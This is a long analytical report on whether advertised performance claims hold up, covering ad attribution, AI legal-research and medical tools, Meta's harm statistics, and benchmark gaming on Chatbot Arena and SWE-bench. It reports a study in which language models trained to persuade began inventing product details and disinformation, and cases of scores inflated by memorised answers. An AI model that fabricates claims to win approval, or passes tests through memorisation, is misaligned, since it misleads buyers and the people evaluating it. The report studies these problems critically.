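Mumbrella's *‘A crack in the wall’* reports that Meta rejected the allegations and expressed full confidence in its performance reviews, though the statement about reviews concerns Purkayastha's dismissal more than the figures. TipRanks' *Former employee accuses Meta of misleading advertisers* reports that a judge thought the case could have merit but declined to order Meta to keep Purkayastha employed until a full hearing. The allegations are therefore unproven. Even if they are true, an error of 17% to 19% is small compared with the gap in the shoe shop example, where attribution credited the campaign with five times as many sales as it caused.

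### Training AI models to sell

A marketing campaign can produce every sale credited to it and still mislead buyers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether AI models become less truthful when trained to win over an audience.

The researchers used two small open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They told each model to write pairs of sales pitches for real Amazon products and to stay true to the product descriptions. Twenty simulated customers then chose between the pitches in each pair. GPT-4o mini played all the customers, using a short biography for each, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The researchers trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred, and in a second version of the training they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the experiment with campaign speeches for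 real political candidates and social media posts about news articles.

The table shows how often the simulated audience chose the trained model's text over the untrained model's, in percentage points above 50%. It also shows the percentage of texts that GPT-4o judged to have a problem, before and after training. The problem is misrepresentation for sales and what El and Zou call disinformation for the other two tasks.

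| Model and training | Sales: gain | Sales: problem rate | Elections: gain | Elections: problem rate | Social media: gain | Social media: problem rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winners only | +0.1 | 0.91 → 1.43 | +2.4 | 5.70 → 6.97 | +5.4 | 1.66 → 3.97 |
| Qwen, with comments | +0.5 | 0.91 → 1.27 | +3.0 | 5.70 → 7.23 | +7.5 | 1.66 → 4.79 |
| Llama, winners only | +6.3 | 2.28 → 2.41 | +4.2 | 5.08 → 6.41 | +2.8 | 7.78 → 6.64 |
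| Llama, with comments | +5.9 | 2.28 → 2.60 | +4.9 | 5.08 → 6.41 | +2.4 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

Training made most of the texts more persuasive and some of them less accurate. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. But the effects are smaller and less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests.

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version trained on winners only produced the sales increase, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from the version trained with comments. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points with increases in disinformation and populist language from a Qwen model that gained only 2.4 points. Only the social media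 figures all come from the same trained model.

The 14.0% rise is also fragile. It amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times and found the same rate, 2.54%, before and after training in two of those checks, so the whole rise comes from the remaining one. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more, but its pitches hardly won over any more customers, so it isn't a case of greater success with less honesty either.

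Qwen's social media posts are stronger evidence. Training with comments raised the share flagged for disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. However, posts were flagged only if they contained a number that wasn't in the source. This caught a post that put the deaths in a bombing at 80 when the article gave at least 78, but it would miss an invented quotation. By the same test, Llama's posts became more accurate after training, and they also won more likes.

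El and Zou repeated the experiments with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales rose again, by 18% on average. For Llama trained with comments, it rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every check after training gave a higher rate than any check before it. Populist language rose by 19%, although a phrase like "fight for the people" isn't a false claim. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The repeated result makes the rise in misrepresentation more credible than the abstract's 14.0% alone would, but some of the other harms depend on the audience.

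GPT-4o's mistakes also matter more when misrepresentation rates are low. People agreed with its judgements on misrepresentation in 18 of 20 cases, but that sample is too small to show whether it wrongly flags one honest pitch in a hundred. If it does, a large part of a 1% or 2% misrepresentation rate could be error.

### Did real people prefer the trained pitches?

El and Zou also showed people pairs of pitches from Llama before and after training with comments, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. The reported odds of this happening by chance are under 1 in 6,000, but that calculation treats all 925 answers as independent. They came from 38 people judging 49 products, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

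This check shows that the gain in persuasion carried over to people, at least in a survey where nobody spent money. It doesn't show that false claims persuaded them, because at the measured rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a misrepresentation. Most of the extra appeal must have come from pitches that GPT-4o classified as honest.

Pitches can therefore become more persuasive with little loss of accuracy. With the second audience, Qwen trained with comments gained 7.8 points in sales, while its misrepresentation rate rose only from 1.17% to about 1.24%. A seller who checked every pitch against the product description could probably remove the false claims and keep most of the gain. The training didn't encourage such checks, because the customers saw only the pitches and couldn't tell that the silicone was invented. El and Zou suggest that real customers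 might punish fabrications, which could make training on their reactions safer.

### When the customer is an AI agent

If people start using AI agents to shop, sellers will have a reason to write for the agents. El and Zou point out that a simulated customer would then be a realistic one. Their sales results can be read as a small test of this, since GPT-4o mini made all the choices. Rewriting the pitch changed which product the AI customer chose, even though the products stayed the same. Llama's trained pitches won about 56% of the time with the first audience and 57% to 59% with the second.

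The researchers also trained GPT-4o mini to sell to customers played by GPT-4o mini. Its pitches won 55% to 58% of the time. Style could explain part of this, as El and Zou acknowledge that a simulated audience may favour text resembling its own. That part of the success would reflect only appearance, because a shopper gains nothing from a listing that sounds like their assistant. If many people used the same assistant, the same trick could work on all of them.

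But a real shopping agent would have a different job. El and Zou told the simulated customers to choose in character, as Dorothy might, and gave them only two pitches to go on. An agent told to find the best product could compare prices, read reviews and check the pitch against the specifications. It could do this more patiently than most people, so AI shoppers might be harder to mislead than human ones.

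### Holding some people back

The most reliable way to find out what advertising causes is to use a *holdout*, a random group of people who don't see the advertisement. Meta offers this as a Lift test. The advertisement still enters each auction for people in the holdout, but if it wins, Meta shows them the runner-up, which is what they would have seen if the campaign had never run. Burtch and colleagues checked 3,204 Lift tests and found meaningful differences between the groups in only 0.16% of comparisons, compared with 22% for A/B tests.

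Meta charges nothing extra for the test. It loses the difference between what it charges for the winning advertisement and the runner-up, which Gordon and colleagues describe as small because so many advertisers compete. The advertiser loses any sales the campaign would have caused in the holdout group, which was 10% of the audience in the median trial they studied. Even so, some advertisers face internal pressure to skip the holdout and reach as many people as possible.

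A small holdout loses fewer sales but gives a less precise estimate. If the shoe shop held out 10% of its audience of 100,000, it would estimate that the campaign added 0.4 buyers per 100 people, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.26. The shop could be confident that the advertisement worked, but it needs 0.5 extra buyers per 100 to cover its costs, so it couldn't tell whether the campaign had paid for itself. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 690,000 people with a 10% holdout, or 270,000 with an even split. The median trial on Facebook had over 7 million people, more than most small businesses could reach.

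Holdouts also don't let advertisers reliably compare two advertisements. Braun and Schwartz note that each advertisement's lift applies to the people the platform chose for it, so a difference in lift could come from differences between the audiences. An advertiser who doesn't want to rely on a platform's tools can switch advertising off in some regions, as eBay did, but regions differ from each other more than large random groups of people do, so the results are noisier.

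A holdout that measures only sales also doesn't protect customers. If falsely describing a watch case as silicone persuades people to buy it, those sales are incremental, and the false pitch will show a higher lift than an honest one. To detect the harm, the seller would have to follow both groups after the sale and compare returns, complaints and repeat purchases. This would take longer than counting sales and need a larger test, because only a small share of either group will have bought anything.

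## Do advertised claims about AI products and platforms hold up when checked?

A false claim can itself drive sales, so sales figures don't show whether an advertisement is true. Regulators, academics and courts have directly tested claims about several AI products, as well as statements Meta made about its own platforms. The table compares some of these claims with what later checks found. Epic's scores run from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect).

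| Product | Claim | Result when checked |
|---|---|---|
| Workado's AI-text detector | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text |
| Nate's shopping app | AI completes all but unusual purchases | AI completed effectively none (alleged) |
| Lexis+ AI | "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" | 17% of answers false or wrongly sourced |
| Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research | About 90% accurate | 42% accurate |
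| Epic's first sepsis model | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Epic's second sepsis model | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Epic's deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Instagram | Bullying in 0.05% to 0.06% of views | 26% of under-16s saw hostility over identity in a week |

The Westlaw and Instagram comparisons are less fair than the others, because the two Westlaw figures come from different sets of questions and the two Instagram figures measure different things.

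### Workado's AI detector

Workado sold a tool for telling AI writing from human writing. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, alleged that the company had advertised the tool as 98% accurate, while independent testing on general text found 53%. According to the FTC's analysis of the case (2025), the claim covered all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. CyberScoop reported that Workado took the model from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and did not build or train it. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025) adds that the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, and that Workado never tested it on the marketing copy and other plain text its customers usually submitted. The 98% figure may have been about right for academic writing, in which case the mistake was advertising it for other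 kinds of text.

Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* quotes an FTC director who said the product did "no better than a coin toss". The comparison is accurate if 53% is the share of all texts the tool classified correctly, as the FTC's announcement suggests. Truth in Advertising instead describes it as the share of AI-written texts the tool caught. A detector that caught 53% of those and never flagged human writing would correctly classify about 77% of an even mix of AI and human texts, still far below the advertised 98%.

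Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the FTC has long held that anyone who advertises a fact about a product implies that they have a reasonable basis for it. A company must therefore have evidence for an accuracy figure before publishing it. Without that evidence, the company breaks the rule even if the figure turns out to be right and it didn't mean to mislead anyone, so the FTC doesn't have to prove that the claim is false.

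Similarly, under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts and authorities can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak. Britain's advertising code also requires marketers to hold evidence before they publish. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first.

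Workado settled with the FTC, whose final order stops it from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. CyberScoop reports that Workado must also retract its claims and notify customers. The order doesn't require it to improve the detector.

### Nate's automated checkout

*AI washing* means exaggerating how much a product or company relies on AI. Nate was an app that let shoppers tap "buy" on an item they found online and skip the checkout. The US Department of Justice alleges that its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed these purchases except in certain "edge cases", when the true automation rate was effectively zero. Prosecutors say people did the work instead, and that Saniger told employees to keep the rate secret. The Information had already reported in 2022 that Nate was using human labour (Fortune, 2025).

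A shopper might never have noticed, because the trainers arrived either way. The claim mattered more to investors, because a company that uses software to complete purchases can handle ten times as many orders at little extra cost, whereas one that uses workers needs roughly ten times as many of them.

US securities law forbids anyone selling shares from making an untrue statement about a material fact, or leaving out a material fact when the omission makes their other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The rule protects investors in private start-ups as well as in listed companies. A criminal prosecutor has to prove intent, which the FTC doesn't, so the indictment focuses on what Saniger knew and concealed. A founder who honestly believed a faulty internal report on automation could mislead investors just as badly without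 committing fraud.

### Legal research tools

A language model *hallucinates* when it presents false information as fact. Several lawyers have got into trouble for citing court cases that a chatbot made up. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate the American market for legal research, sell tools meant to prevent this. The tools search a legal database for relevant documents, then give them to a language model with the user's question. LexisNexis advertised linked citations that were "100% hallucination-free", and a Thomson Reuters executive said the method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

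For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to the tools and marked the answers by hand. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools fail. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it. It counted as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and answers without sources counted as incomplete. The last column, calculated from the others, excludes incomplete answers.

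| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Searching a database therefore helps, as the vendors said, but they were wrong that it nearly eliminates hallucinations.

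LexisNexis replied that it had not promised perfection, only that every linked citation would be free of hallucination. That promise holds only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case decided by another judge. They point out that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also meet this standard. They think misleading citations to real cases may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the source to notice the error.

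The only Thomson Reuters product in the first version of the study was Ask Practical Law AI, which searches articles about legal practice rather than court decisions. Thomson Reuters objected that researchers should test a product on its intended use, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). LawSites (2024) also called the comparison with LexisNexis unfair. The comparison was unfair, but Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to a more suitable product. It granted access after the first results came out. That product gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also hallucinated about twice as often.

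Thomson Reuters then said that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", as Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reports. Both figures could be right if customers ask easier questions. The tools did best on the 22 questions that contained a false premise, so trick questions don't explain the gap. Strict marking probably explains some of it, because one false statement failed a whole answer and Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. But even if every incomplete answer had counted as accurate, Westlaw would have scored only 67%. An outsider would need the questions and marking rules from the internal tests to decide between the two figures.

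The researchers ran their tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool before they published. Their figures show that the claims were too strong at the time, but they don't measure how well the tools work now.

### Epic's sepsis models

Epic Systems, whose hospital record-keeping software has about 41% of the US inpatient market, also supplies models that predict which patients will get worse. One of them estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic describes its models' performance with a figure called the AUROC. For the sepsis model, this is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't.

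Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, released in 2018. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it caught a third of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined this result with two later studies and got 0.65. None of the eleven results they pooled was above 0.72.

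Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest why Epic's own figures were higher. The model used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who prescribes them may already suspect an infection. The model also worked less well outside the hospitals where Epic developed it, and Epic had judged it against labels that didn't follow the clinical definition of sepsis.

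In 2022 Epic replaced it with a different kind of model that addressed these problems and that each hospital could adjust using its own records. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, which roughly matched or exceeded Epic's claim of 0.83 to 0.86. It beat the old version at all four systems, though the old version's scores of 0.65 to 0.84 show that it had worked well in some places.

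The test favoured the new version in two ways. All four health systems had adjusted it to their own patients, which other buyers may not do. On Epic's advice, the researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

A model with a good AUROC can also produce mostly false alerts. In 1,000 visits at Michigan, about 41 patients would develop sepsis. An alert threshold that catches 60% of them flags about 25 patients with sepsis and about 163 without it, so only 13% of flagged patients have sepsis. At the best of the four sites, the figure was 26%. A hospital that chose the model for its AUROC could easily be surprised by the number of false alarms its nurses had to handle. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

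Patel and colleagues also checked Epic's other models. The deterioration index, which predicts emergency transfers to intensive care and deaths on the ward, scored 0.79, compared with Epic's figure of 0.80. They report that the models for readmission and end-of-life care fell short of Epic's figures, but neither shortfall is as clear as that of the first sepsis model. For readmission, the combined estimate was 0.70, and Epic's figure of 0.73 was at the top of the researchers' margin of error. For end-of-life care, the combined estimate was 0.76 and Epic's figure was 0.89. However, two of the three studies covered only cancer patients, and the third, which was far larger, found 0.82.

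### Meta's figures on harmful content

Meta regularly publishes the *prevalence* of content that breaks its rules, which is the share of all views that such content receives. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram at 0.05% to 0.06% in the third quarter of 2021, or five to six views in every 10,000.

That summer, Instagram had asked its users about bad experiences in the past week. According to company slides that became a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024), the survey was meant to cover more than rule violations. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a news report reposted by afridaynews, gives some of the results for users under 16. Of these users, 26% recalled a bad experience from seeing hostility towards someone over race, religion or identity, more than a fifth had felt worse about themselves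 after viewing other people's posts, and 13% had received unwanted sexual advances. States suing Meta alleged that the company reassured the public with its low published rates while its own surveys showed far more harm.

The two measures are less contradictory than they seem. Suppose a teenager sees 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week, and 0.055% of them are bullying. If the bullying is spread evenly, the teenager will see an average of 0.77 such posts a week, and about 54% of teenagers like this will see at least one in a given week. The published per-view rate could therefore be accurate and still mislead parents, who want to know how likely their child is to see bullying.

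The survey also counted experiences that prevalence leaves out. A post that makes someone feel worse about their own life usually breaks no rule. The difference between the two figures therefore does not show that Meta understated the same harm by a factor of several hundred.

Meta's spokesman answered that the survey covered users worldwide and hadn't precisely defined unwanted advances. The company had also revised the first results downwards. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the outside accounting firm EY concluded that Meta's published figures for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated according to Meta's own criteria. That is good evidence that Meta calculated them properly, but EY was not asked whether views were the right thing to count. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) still uses prevalence, which it gives as 0.14% to 0.15%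 for violent and graphic content on Instagram in the second quarter of 2026.

### The 2026 cases against Meta

A New Mexico jury came closest to ruling on this gap. In March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, it found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation and harm to children's mental health (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Lee, who covered the trial for the Associated Press, describes a checklist of what the state said Meta had failed to disclose, including the prevalence of content about teenage suicide and problems enforcing the ban on users under 13. The jury also considered specific statements by Mark Zuckerberg and other executives. The verdict therefore covers much more than the prevalence reports and doesn't establish that they would have been misleading on their own.

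The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state's Unfair Practices Act allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the total implies at least 75,000 violations (JURIST, *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*, 2026). Meta maintained that it had been truthful about safety and that the state's investigation was flawed, according to a news report reposted as techyes' *Meta new mexico jury verdict* (2026). Meta planned to appeal (TheWrap, *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*). In August, the state won a further ruling that Meta was a public nuisance, and a $567 million judgment (Raw Story, *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment*, 2026).

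A larger case, over claims that Meta had designed its platforms to be addictive to children and had misled the public about the risks, went to federal trial in Oakland on 18 August. The states announced a settlement eight days later, before a verdict. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes payments of up to $17 billion over ten years, a ban on misleading statements about safety features, and an independent auditor. Teenagers would get a default limit of two hours a day and could choose a feed that isn't personalised. The settlement needed a court's approval.

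*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta put the total at $18 billion, apparently including a separate award for Texas. Meta said that 30% of the money depended on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying the same amount between them. Meta could therefore pay much less than the headline figure.

In October, a judge imposed an even larger penalty, ordering Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) describes it as the company's largest fine. But the trial was mostly about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, according to MediaPost's *Jury Finds Meta Deceived Users About Privacy, Content Moderation* (2026).

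Other claims are still in dispute. In May 2026, Santa Clara County in California sued Meta over scam advertisements. The county alleges that Meta limited its enforcement whenever action against fraud threatened advertising income (Quartz, 2026).

### How often do claims fail?

These cases don't show how often advertised claims hold up, because they aren't a random sample. A regulator with a small staff will pursue a detector advertised as 98% accurate that scores 53%, rather than one that scores 94%. Academics also tend to test bold claims about widely used products. Many companies call their products "smart" or "powerful", which is too vague to test, and the duty to hold evidence for claims may encourage more companies to use such terms.

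Settlements and unproven charges add to the difficulty of checking advertised claims. Workado's order settled allegations that no court had tested, and the charges over Nate are the prosecution's account. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or to avoid a small chance of an enormous penalty. Meta said in a court filing that penalties in the Oakland case could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought a penalty that large was unlikely, if not impossible.

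The size of a penalty is also a poor measure of the gap between advertised and actual performance. New Mexico's law multiplies a fixed maximum by the number of violations, so a slightly misleading statement to millions of people can cost more than a wildly false one to a few hundred.

The review of Epic's models comes closest to a systematic check, because Patel and colleagues looked for every published outside test of the company's tools. But hospitals may be more likely to test a model, or to publish the result, if they suspect it has a problem.

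Researchers could estimate how often claims fail by listing AI companies' specific advertised performance claims, including benchmark scores at model launches, and testing a random sample. A sample of 100 would give the failure rate to within about 10 percentage points. This would be expensive if each test needed as much expert marking as the one on legal research tools. Researchers would also need companies to grant access to their products, as Thomson Reuters did only after the first results were public.

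## How do benchmark scores come to overstate what a model can do?

AI developers usually advertise new models with benchmark scores, which outsiders can often check by putting the same questions to the same model. But even a reproducible score may overstate what the model can do. The developer may have tested many versions and published only the best score, or trained the model on the questions. The marking may also be faulty, accepting incomplete work or rejecting good work unless the model has memorised what the marking requires.

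### How Chatbot Arena rates models

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project and is now run by a group called LMArena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Because visitors can ask anything, developers have no fixed list of questions to prepare for. The site became the most closely watched public ranking of chatbots.

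Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain how it turns votes into ratings. Counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena instead looks for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes, assuming that the probability of model A beating model B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. This is the curve used to train reward models, on a different scale. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. Two models can be compared without ever meeting, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points.

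The method assumes that each published rating comes from an ordinary sample of votes. That assumption fails if a developer sees several ratings and publishes only the highest.

### Private testing

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected head-to-head comparisons from LMArena and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They found 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google, plus another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The developers didn't have to publish any of these models' scores. The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their origins. For example, several of LMArena's own test systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and has its own models on LMArena, as the paper discloses.

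In the researchers' simulation, a developer who tested 20 versions and kept the best gained about 50 points. (A summary in the same paper gives 100 points for 10 versions, which doesn't match.) The result depends mainly on how much the versions are assumed to differ. If all 27 versions were identical and each got 3,000 votes, luck alone would make the best score about 13 points too high. If their true ratings instead varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an illustration, the best of 27 would score about 42 points above the average version. By the formula for picking the highest score, about 38 of those points would be real and 4 would be luck.

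The researchers also tried this on the Arena itself. They submitted one Cohere model twice under different names, and the copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference between the copies. The 38-point difference is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Anyone who published the better of two identical copies' ratings would gain about 6 points on average.

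### Training on the Arena's requests

A developer that runs its own model for the Arena sees every request the model receives, so it gets more data when the model appears in more battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The data helps with future battles because visitors repeat requests. Of the requests made in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

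The researchers tested how much such data could help by training three copies of a small model, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from the Arena. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from the site. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time.

The last figure is 112% higher than the first, which is the "112%" in the paper's abstract. This is the relative gain from training on Arena data, not from picking the best of many versions, and no human voters took part.

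On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the training fitted the model to the Arena without making it better in general. That may be right, but MMLU could easily miss an improvement in answering everyday requests. The Arena's requests come from real people, so a model that learns to answer them well may be more useful to those people.

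### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed most of the findings. LMArena denied having a secret policy, saying that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It said large companies tested more models because they built more. Counting image models, it said it had helped Cohere test nine since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It also said that it published scores only for publicly available models and showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

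LMArena also noted that the ratings of the identical copies fell within each other's margins of error, and that the 112% figure came from a fixed test with an AI judge. It objected to a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. Little of that dispute remains, since the paper now gives fully open-source models 8.9% of the data and open-weight models 29.7%, a total of 38.6%.

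LMArena's main objection was to the simulation. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, apparently by the Arena's team, argues that it mixed luck with real differences between versions. In the note's own simulation of identical versions, the gain was only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fresh votes after release would shrink it towards zero. LMArena doesn't regard the gain from real differences as a problem, because it considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's purpose.

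LMArena is right that luck explains little of the gain, but a developer who submits 27 versions gets the score of its best one, while a developer who can submit only one gets an average result. In the example with real differences, the developer with 27 versions would outscore a rival whose models were 30 points better on average. The best version here is the one most popular with the Arena's voters, who usually can't check whether an answer is correct. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, complained that the Arena's first replies on X didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish the winner.

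The operators promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. If a developer tested more than 10 at once, the winner's score would be provisional until it received 2,000 new votes. They also promised to mark retired models clearly. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on old requests, even as the mix of languages changes. English fell from over 80% of requests in 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025.

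### Llama 4

LMArena's defence assumes that the version people vote for is the one they can use. This wasn't true of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released on 5 April 2025.

Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for its Maverick model, which put it second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that, according to the small print, this rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation, which was different from the version people could download. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. However, The Verge found that Meta hadn't explicitly broken the rules.

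LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version wrote longer answers than other models, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the model dropped from second place to fifth. The downloadable version ranked 32nd after LMArena added it.

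The fall to 32nd probably exaggerates the difference in quality. Many of the models had similar ratings, and the same ranking put older Qwen models above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Maverick scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an index that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, compiles from seven standard tests. But anyone who chose Maverick because it was second on the Arena got a different model from the one that had ranked second.

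A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran its generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained on test questions. He blamed the models' uneven quality on early technical problems at the services running them.

Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, as admitting to the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". LeCun said the team had raised its scores by using different models for different benchmarks. By his account, Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was leaving to launch a start-up and had little reason to protect Meta. His account goes further than the small print, which covered only one benchmark, but it doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, since a company can choose a different model for each test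 without training any of them on the questions.

### SWE-bench and its faulty tests

Software marks the answers in coding benchmarks, so the scores don't depend on voters' tastes. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model gets a bug report from one of 12 open-source projects and has to change the code to fix the bug. The change must pass tests the model can't see, which programmers wrote for the original fix, and must not break anything that worked before.

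The original SWE-bench marked models too harshly, which made them look worse than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task based on a bug report about a setting that a program ignored. The tests required a warning message in the original programmers' exact wording, although the report never asked for a warning. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, and discarded any task in which one or more of three reviewers saw a serious fault. In August 2024 it released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. The new set contained fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

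Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the new set and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It later withdrew its support for the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows what OpenAI's three reviews found.

| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1,699 | 68.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 hard tasks out of 500 | 59.4% of the 138 |
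| SWE-Bench Pro | All 731 public tasks, with 286 examined closely | 27.4% (AI agents and a researcher) or 34.1% (engineers) |

The 59.4% is 82 of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the description left out, such as naming a new function `get_annotation`. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one bug report described a single fault, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

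Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left the top models almost no room to improve by writing better code.

### Answers in the training data

Faulty tests normally lower scores. But when a test requires details that the task description omits, a model that has seen the original fix may know them and pass where a better programmer would fail.

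OpenAI noticed that memory can raise benchmark scores when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task required adding a setting called `edit_only` to Django, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a setting in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark. Memory may have added more than that if it also helped with sound tasks, or less if some of the 31 solutions were good guesses.

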